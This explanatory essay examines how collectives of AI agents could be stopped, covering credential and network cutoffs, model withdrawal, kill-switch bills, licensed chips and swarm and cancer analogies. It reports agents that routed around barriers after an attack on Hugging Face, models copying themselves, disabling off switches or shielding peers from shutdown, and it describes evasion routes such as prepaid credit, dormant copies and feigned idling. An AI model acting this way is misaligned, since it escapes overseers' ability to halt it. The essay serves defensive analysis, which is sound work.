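| Money | The account holder, a bank or a card company | Minutes, but prepaid credit remains | The owner's other payments | Use prepaid credit, cryptocurrency or free services |
| Network access | The machine's owner, an internet provider or a cloud company | Minutes for one machine, much longer across several countries | Everything else on the connection | Use another connection or work offline |
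| Communication services | The company that runs the service | Minutes | Other users' messages, if the whole service closes | Use another service or any shared file |

Cancelling credentials is often the most precise of these measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials involved. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product presumably can't block credentials that another company manages.

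How precisely agents can be cut off also depends on how their owner set them up. The OpenAI agents all shared one login for the package store, so cancelling it would also have cut off every agent that was using the store properly. Cancelling a login may also not take effect immediately, because many services give a program a temporary pass after it logs in. The cancellation prevents new passes, but an existing one may keep working until it expires.

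Cutting off an agent's money stops it more slowly. If an agent spends $2.50 an hour on model use and has $60 of prepaid credit, it can run for another 24 hours after its owner's bank blocks the card. Closing a communication service takes effect at once, but it only stops the agents from communicating there. The OpenAI agents had a new message board within days of losing the first.

Cutting network access affects agents differently depending on where their model runs. An OpenClaw agent that calls a commercial model can no longer reach that model. An agent whose model runs on its own machine can keep editing files there and rejoin the others when the connection returns.

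### When a provider withdraws a model

A model provider can quickly cut off its users worldwide. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a headline that put the notice at 90 minutes. Every agent that called those models lost access to them, regardless of who owned it or where it ran.

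The order would have been a weak way to stop a collective, though that wasn't its aim, because agents' owners could switch to an older Claude model or another company's model. Anthropic also restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

Businesses have good reasons to make it easy to switch providers. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* warns companies that an agent tied to one provider will break if the government orders that provider offline. It recommends sending requests through a proxy, a program that can redirect them to another provider or to a model on the company's own servers. This protects the company's customers from an outage, but it also means that taking one provider offline no longer stops the company's agents. The company can, however, halt all its own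 agents at the proxy.

A provider can suspend the accounts that belong to a collective instead of withdrawing a whole model. This spares other customers, but the provider first has to identify those accounts. It may be able to do so from the text the agents send, for example if many accounts mention the same message board. It would also have to warn other providers, or the agents' owners could open accounts elsewhere.

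### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without further permission. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer goes out of business. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and each can be copied again. OpenAI could shut off the model behind most of the July agents because it had not released the weights.

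The 200 agents in the earlier example that ran a model on their owners' hardware are therefore the hardest to stop. No model provider can cut them off, so someone has to reach 200 owners or their internet providers.

Large open-weight models still need a lot of computing power. At half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a server to run it. A model with 20 billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Agents that lose their commercial model may have to choose between a large open-weight model on a cloud company's machines, which the company can switch off, and a smaller, usually less capable one on a personal computer. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can cut them off just as a commercial model's provider can.

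Agents could also avoid being stopped by copying themselves. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. But a copy still needs a machine to run on, and if it calls a commercial model, it also needs an account.

### What the law requires

Perez argues that the law should require ways to stop agents that don't need their cooperation. Results such as Thornley's theorems suggest that designers can't guarantee a stop from inside an agent, so Perez wants permissions that limit what an agent can do beforehand and cutoffs that work from outside. The proposal has three main parts:

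- Companies would have a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each place where someone could halt it.
- A public authority could order a stop at the level of infrastructure in an emergency.
- Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that justifies a stop.

A stop may come too late or reach only part of a system, so Perez also calls for backup channels and for plans to contain and repair the damage.

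To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. That figure may be too high for AI failures in general, since an incident that someone stops early is less likely to enter such a database. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means for agentic systems, and mostly the authority to act for harms such as fraud and deepfakes. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance documents Perez surveyed contained binding requirements about stopping. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but doesn't specify who may order a suspension or when the system may restart.

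The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. Suspending accounts is the most useful of these against a collective like the OpenClaw agents, because it could spare other customers.

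The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion.

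The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Arguably, the agents had left the test once they broke into another company, but the second exclusion would still apply. The bill would also do little about downloaded models, because a person running one at home is not a covered company.

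In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the country but let the companies decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to speed his bill through on 16 September, but another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked the attempt.

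### Chips that need a licence

Controlling computing power could also stop agents that run on downloaded models. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. In a similar proposal that year, reported by Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew a licence stored on each chip, and the chip would slow down or stop working if the licence expired. An agent couldn't avoid this by switching models, because it would affect every model on the chip.

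Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would have to be hardened against sophisticated attacks, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips included it. Older chips would also keep working without a licence. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, those sold before the rule took effect would still provide an eighth of all computing power three years later, far more than a few thousand agents need. Agents with small models could also use ordinary computers, which a rule for advanced chips wouldn't cover.

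Refusing to renew a chip's licence also stops its legitimate work. A chip in a data centre may serve a hostile agent one second and a hospital the next. A cloud company can shut down the agent's rented machine without interrupting the chip's other work. Licensed chips would therefore be most useful where the company that runs the machines won't help or has lost control of them.

### When agents have spread around the world

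Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined an extreme case for RAND, an American research organisation. A rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat. Vermeer considered three measures that a government could in principle take alone and at short notice:

- *Electromagnetic pulse.* A nuclear explosion high above the Earth would damage electronics over a wide area. After an American test in 1962, streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse would hit power grids and hospitals as well as data centres, and nobody knows how much modern equipment would survive it.
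- *Internet shutdown.* A government could interfere with the protocols that let separate networks exchange traffic. According to 112.ua, which summarises Vermeer's analysis, the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy that a full disconnection could be practically impossible.
- *Specialised AI.* A government could release another AI system to fight the first. The rogue AI might turn this system to its own advantage, and the consequences would be unpredictable.

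According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of these last resorts reliable. That is a good reason not to count on them, but it is little evidence about smaller collectives such as the July agents, which depended on one company's systems. An internet shutdown has the further weakness that agents in the same data centre could keep working together.

RAND also tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. The participants first responded to a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

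The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that by that point it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to rogue agents. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Their pessimism is weak evidence about what is technically possible, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely. The difficulty of identifying who was responsible is more realistic. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when nobody could have known which company's models or accounts to cut off until someone traced the attack to OpenAI's agents.

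*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots. Current agents rely on people for the last two, but the list helps in judging how far a response has to go. The paper proposes matching the response to the cause. If agents get out of control by accident, for example by reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene, an automatic cutoff that is easy to reset may be enough, like a halt in stock trading. If an AI system is deliberately resisting, officials would escalate from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply.

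Gruetzemacher also warns against restoring services too soon. A hostile system could leave dormant copies on many devices and start them when the power or network returned. The authorities would therefore have to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, but each extra day of shutdown would do more harm to everyone else.

### Collateral damage and misuse

Even a much smaller shutdown can hurt people who have nothing to do with the agents. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly because AI is spreading throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Anthropic's withdrawal in June affected every user of two models.

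One reply is to use the narrowest measure that works. The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security, when it writes the rules, to consider partial steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving essential work to an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher adds that better backups would make officials more willing to order a shutdown in a real emergency, because they would expect it to do less harm. But the backups have to be selective. If every customer's requests move automatically to an earlier model, requests from the agents that the order was meant to stop will move too. A hospital could instead have a reserved service that accepts only the hospital's credentials and performs only a few approved tasks.

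Others worry more about who holds the power. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the June order showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The government had disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) likewise objects that kill-switch proposals don't make clear who would use the switches, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified.

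The House bill addresses some of these objections. It names who may give an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company challenge the order in a federal appeals court. But its protections are weak in the first days, when an unjustified order could do most of its damage. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The bill also sets no conditions for ending an order. A shutdown power with a fixed expiry date, renewable only with fresh evidence, would be harder to misuse.

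An attacker might also seize the power to shut agents down. Slashdot reports a warning that a badly implemented chip licence could become a target for cybercriminals, and the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title. The danger is real for a single switch that could turn off every chip or model at once. It is much smaller if separate companies can each stop only their own service, as Perez proposes, but they may then act too slowly to stop agents that can move between providers.

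Leaving the decision entirely to companies, as Kennedy prefers, would limit political misuse, but a company loses money when it shuts down its own product and may not recognise the danger. People can also fail to use a switch within reach. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and caught his clothing in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. OpenAI's staff missed a similar chance on 27 June. It makes sense to let many people order a stop to a single account or test, and to forgive false alarms. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use should require stronger evidence and approval from more than one party.

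## Do natural and robot swarms show that AI networks can be stopped?

An operator can withdraw what a group of agents depends on only if somebody controls it. Otherwise the stop has to work through the agents themselves, as it does among bees. People draw opposite lessons from swarms about whether that could succeed. The hopeful argument is:

1. Bees, ants and robots stop joint activities without a central controller.
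2. They do so by following local rules, such as giving up a dance after several stop signals.
3. Developers can build similar rules into AI agents.
4. The agents will keep following those rules.
5. Therefore, developers can make a network of AI agents stoppable.

The doubtful argument starts from the same swarms:

1. A decentralized system survives the loss of any few members.
2. So no single member can end it by stopping.
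3. A stop must therefore reach nearly all the members before new ones replace them.
4. Capable agents may adapt to the stop.
5. Therefore, no stop is reliable.

Both arguments contain true premises, and both conclusions go too far.

### Whom a natural stop serves

Bees and ants use signals to stop individual activities without a controller, and the colony carries on, usually better off. These signals presumably evolved because colonies that wasted fewer workers left more offspring. No such pressure favoured a rule for halting when an outsider asks.

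People who wanted to control a group from outside had to find another way to influence it, such as robots that smelled like cockroaches or a transmitter above the Kilobots. Swarms therefore show only that local rules can end an activity if ending it is good for the group or if someone designed the rules for that purpose, which is not enough to show that AI networks can be stopped.

AI agents have designers, but each designer sets the rules only for its own agents. Reid and colleagues contrast systems governed by one organisation with open environments, where persistent agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. A single organisation can build a stopping rule into every agent it runs. In an open environment, agents without the rule can join at any time and may keep a project going after the others stop.

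### Why bees can trust each other's signals

A stop signal is useful only if its receivers can usually rely on it. Honeybee signals are reliable partly because the bees largely benefit from the same outcomes and partly because they suppress members that act against the colony.

Biologists measure shared genetic interest by relatedness, the chance that a given gene in one animal is also in its relative through common descent. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Each of her genes has a 1/2 chance of reaching a given son. For the queen's sons, who are her brothers, the figure is only 1/4, because a gene has a 1/2 chance of having come from the queen and then a 1/2 chance of having reached the brother too. If the queen mated with n unrelated males that fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to the other workers'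 sons is

1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Males the queen mated with | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Each worker would gain most from having her own sons. But if the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she also gains by stopping the others from breeding. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. As this reasoning predicts, *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) found that workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

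Honey bee colonies keep worker egg-laying down by continuous policing, and it would return if the policing ended. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to trace eggs in four colonies and estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs, although only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. When Visscher placed worker-laid eggs in colonies with a queen, bees removed half of them in about 27 minutes.

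Kinship alone would not keep most workers from laying eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008) explain in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that in a large colony without policing, natural selection should lead a share (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the workers to lay eggs, where r is the relatedness among workers. For honeybees, r is about 0.3, so the predicted share is 54%. In real colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs, compared with no more than 0.1% in colonies with a queen.

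Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. Hammond and Keller compared 50 species in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) and found that relatedness did not predict how many males were workers' sons. They argue that policing also benefits the colony because egg-laying workers make it less productive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply that a later analysis of more than 100 species did find the predicted link, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained. On either account, the colony depends on enforcement as well as family ties.

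Nobody seems to have shown that bees punish false stop signals. Policing probably helps only indirectly, by removing most of what a worker could gain from deceiving the colony.

Copies of an AI model share all their weights, but this doesn't give them a common interest the way shared genes do, because each copy may have its own task. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to their partners in a game, and higher similarity could make them more cooperative. But their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, and many expected a similar partner to make the same choice they did. Some, including GPT models, tended to treat even an identical partner as a separate decision-maker and refused to cooperate.

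A common interest among agents may not help an operator stop them. If all the agents benefit from continuing, they can send each other honest signals and still ignore the operator's signal to stop. They may protect one another, as some models did when a peer faced shutdown. A group that policed its members could also punish those that stopped.

### A forged queen

Even good enforcement can fail against a forged signal. In South Africa, some Cape honeybee workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, activate their ovaries and produce a scent like a queen's. The real queen is lost, the intruders' offspring take over, and the colony eventually dies. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019), this has destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. The intruders are nearly identical genetically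 because they all descend from a single worker.

Neumann and Pirk put 50 of these bees into each of four healthy colonies, and repeated the trial with new bees after the first had ended. On average, the colonies removed 20% of the remaining intruders a day in the first trial and 39% in the second. The intruders' uniformity may have made them easier to learn to recognize, but the colonies also removed a more varied group of Cape bees faster the second time, so uniformity cannot fully explain the improvement.

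AI agents can forge signals far more easily than bees can, so stop orders need signatures. Unlike bees, agents can also question a stop order, for example by asking whether it covers their own task. This may prevent some mistaken stops, but agents can also talk each other out of correct ones. They can do so outside the channels their operator controls. Wu, Ying and colleagues describe a separate incident in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers to tasks and ways around restrictions.

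### Cells that ignore the signal to stop

The cells of an animal's body are a harder test of the claim that members will keep following a stopping rule. They are almost genetically identical and normally reproduce only as part of the whole body, so their interests are about as closely aligned as possible. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes several overlapping controls on cell division, some of which make a cell kill itself or permanently stop dividing if it starts to multiply when it shouldn't.

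Cancer begins when mutations let a cell escape these controls. Because only cells that ignore a stop signal keep multiplying, the signal favours the cells that respond to it least. *Hallmarks of cancer and hallmarks of aging* describes this as selection for cells that resist both growth-stopping signals and programmed death, and that can grow without outside signals to do so. Aktipis and colleagues found cancer or similar growths in every major lineage of complex multicellular life, including plants and fungi.

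Cancer cells also start to cooperate with each other. Maley, Boddy and colleagues report in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (2025) that some leave a tumour in clusters, which makes them better at spreading to other organs. Breaking up the clusters might help a patient, but it could also scatter cancer cells through the body.

But cancer is also evidence that a larger group need not be harder to control, provided that its safeguards improve with its size. Whales and elephants have so many cells that they would get far more cancer than they do if every animal's cells carried the same risk. Evolution has evidently strengthened their defences as their bodies grew.

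Mutated cells are an imperfect comparison for AI agents. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a reset can remove an unsafe plan from its text, but a mutated cell can't be reset this way. Selection can still act on AI models during training if agents that ignore interruptions score higher than agents that stop. It can also act on messages, because messages with instructions to keep going and copy the text elsewhere will outlast messages without them.

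Maley and colleagues describe a cancer treatment that combines fasting with chemotherapy. When a patient fasts, normal cells stop dividing but many cancer cells continue, so drugs that attack dividing cells do more damage to the cancer and less to healthy tissue. An operator could use a stop order in a similar way. Once the cooperative agents have halted, the ones still working are much easier to identify and cut off.

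### When a thousand copies make the same mistake

Bees in a colony differ from one another, as do cockroaches and stray ants, but many AI agents run on the same model, and copies of a model tend to do the same thing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. Two copies of a model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the reward was for giving different answers, copies matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%.

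This helps anyone who wants to stop a whole group with one message, but 72% agreement is far from unanimous. If two randomly chosen copies match 72% of the time on a question, between 72% and 85% of all copies must give the most common answer, so in a group of 1,000, at least 150 answer differently. Agents at work also have different histories in their context, which should make them less alike than copies answering the same question.

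*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found in around 53,000 games that copies of an LLM are better at matching each other's choices than at dividing up roles. Copies told to stop all have to make the same choice. If one must stay on to close the files safely, they have to choose differently, and without a name or number to break the tie, they may all stay or all leave, so the operator should pick the agent that stays.

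Whether shared mistakes make a stop more or less reliable depends on how many agents the project needs. Suppose 1,000 agents receive a stop order, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it and carrying on:

| | Each agent errs independently | All agents err together |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent can continue the project** | The stop practically always fails | The stop works 90% of the time |
| **The project needs 300 agents** | The stop practically always works | The stop works 90% of the time |

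If the agents' errors are independent, about 100 agents continue every time. They can keep the project going if it needs only one agent, but not if it needs 300. If the errors are shared, either all the agents stop or all of them continue.

Real models fall between these extremes, but the best ones may be close to the shared case. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer something hidden about a teammate, such as the convention it was following. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. If the errors had been independent, all three copies of Opus would have been wrong together 0.15% of the time. By these figures, when one copy of Opus was wrong, there was about an 82% chance that both of the others were too. Copies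 of the better model were therefore much less useful as a check on each other.

Nobody has measured this for stop orders. If the pattern holds, failures would be rare but would tend to involve the whole group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls such a failure monoculture collapse. A single malicious prompt or unusual situation can make every agent fail at once, and their agreement may make the result look trustworthy.

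Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that several ways of making groups of agents less uniform did not remove the risks. A monitor that runs on a similar model may also miss the same things as the agents it watches.

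### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

Testing agents one at a time can also miss failures that arise only when they interact. De Marzo and colleagues simulated groups of 50 identical agents, changing only how many started with each of two opinions. Groups that started evenly split always settled on the opinion the agents leaned towards. When 90% of the agents started with the other opinion, the group almost always stayed with it. When 70% did, some groups settled on one opinion and some on the other.

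De Marzo and colleagues call the unwanted result collective misalignment, which overstates their evidence. The group held an opinion its members would not have reached from an even start, and nobody was harmed. The experiments by Wu, Ying and colleagues, in which agents completed forbidden actions that others had begun, are closer to real misconduct. Neither study tested how a working group responds to a stop order.

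These results give reason to doubt that agents will keep following their rules. Developers would have to test a stopping rule in groups of agents where most ignore it at the start.

### Where the doubtful argument goes wrong

Many collectives can keep working after losing any few of their members. The July agents lost 11 leading coordinators and many others at once and continued their attack. But not every decentralized system can do this. A honeybee queen gives no orders, yet a colony that loses her and fails to raise another rears a last batch of males and dies out. A system that survives the loss of members may also still fail if it loses a shared dependency, such as a model provider.

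A stop must reach nearly every agent only if a few survivors can continue the work or rebuild the group. In that case, the outcome depends on whether agents are removed faster than they are copied and replaced.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "agents may adapt" to "no stop is reliable". Adapting takes time, and an agent has to notice the stop, find a way around it and still be able to act. An agent that has lost access to its model can do none of these, although others may learn from what happened to it. Defenders can adapt too, as the honeybee colonies did when intruders returned. That agents may adapt is a good reason to avoid relying on one mechanism or using it repeatedly where agents can study it, but it doesn't mean that every mechanism will fail.

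### Cooperative, indifferent and resisting agents

How much of each argument survives depends mainly on how the agents respond to a stop:

| | Cooperative agents | Indifferent agents | Resisting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response to a stop** | They halt when they recognise an authorised order | They carry on with their tasks but don't try to defeat the stop | They try to avoid, delay or undo it |
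| **Will they keep following a stopping rule?** | Yes, if it also holds in groups | Only if something outside the model enforces it | No |
| **Must the stop reach nearly all of them?** | Only if those it misses can continue or restart the work | Only if a few can continue the work | Usually, and before they can prepare |
| **Will they adapt to it?** | Hardly | Sometimes by accident, while looking for another way to finish | Yes, if they get the chance |

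The argument that natural and robot swarms show AI networks can be stopped is nearly right for cooperative agents. Gossip, leases and signed orders can stop these agents without a central controller. The main dangers are forged orders and a misunderstanding that all the copies share.

Indifferent agents may treat a cutoff like any other obstacle, even though they don't set out to escape. An agent that loses one password may try a second because its task requires access. The July agents mostly fit this description. They pursued their tasks through one barrier after another but, as far as the published accounts show, did not resist the ending of their runs. An outside cutoff works on such agents if it also closes the alternative routes.

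The case for doubting that AI networks can be stopped is strongest when the agents resist. Local rules are little use against agents that, like cancer cells, ignore them, forge signals and help each other. The operator then has to withdraw things the agents need and can't replace, before the agents can prepare. If the agents have their own computers, downloaded models and money, the operator may have nothing left to withdraw.

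Real groups are likely to be mixed, and an agent may cooperate with its own shutdown but resist a peer's. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents cooperate, 80 are indifferent and 20 resist. A stop order halts the 900, and revoking the credentials of the agents still at work may halt the 80. But a resisting agent could pretend to obey by staying idle until the operator stops looking, then start again, so the operator should also revoke the credentials of agents that appear to have stopped.
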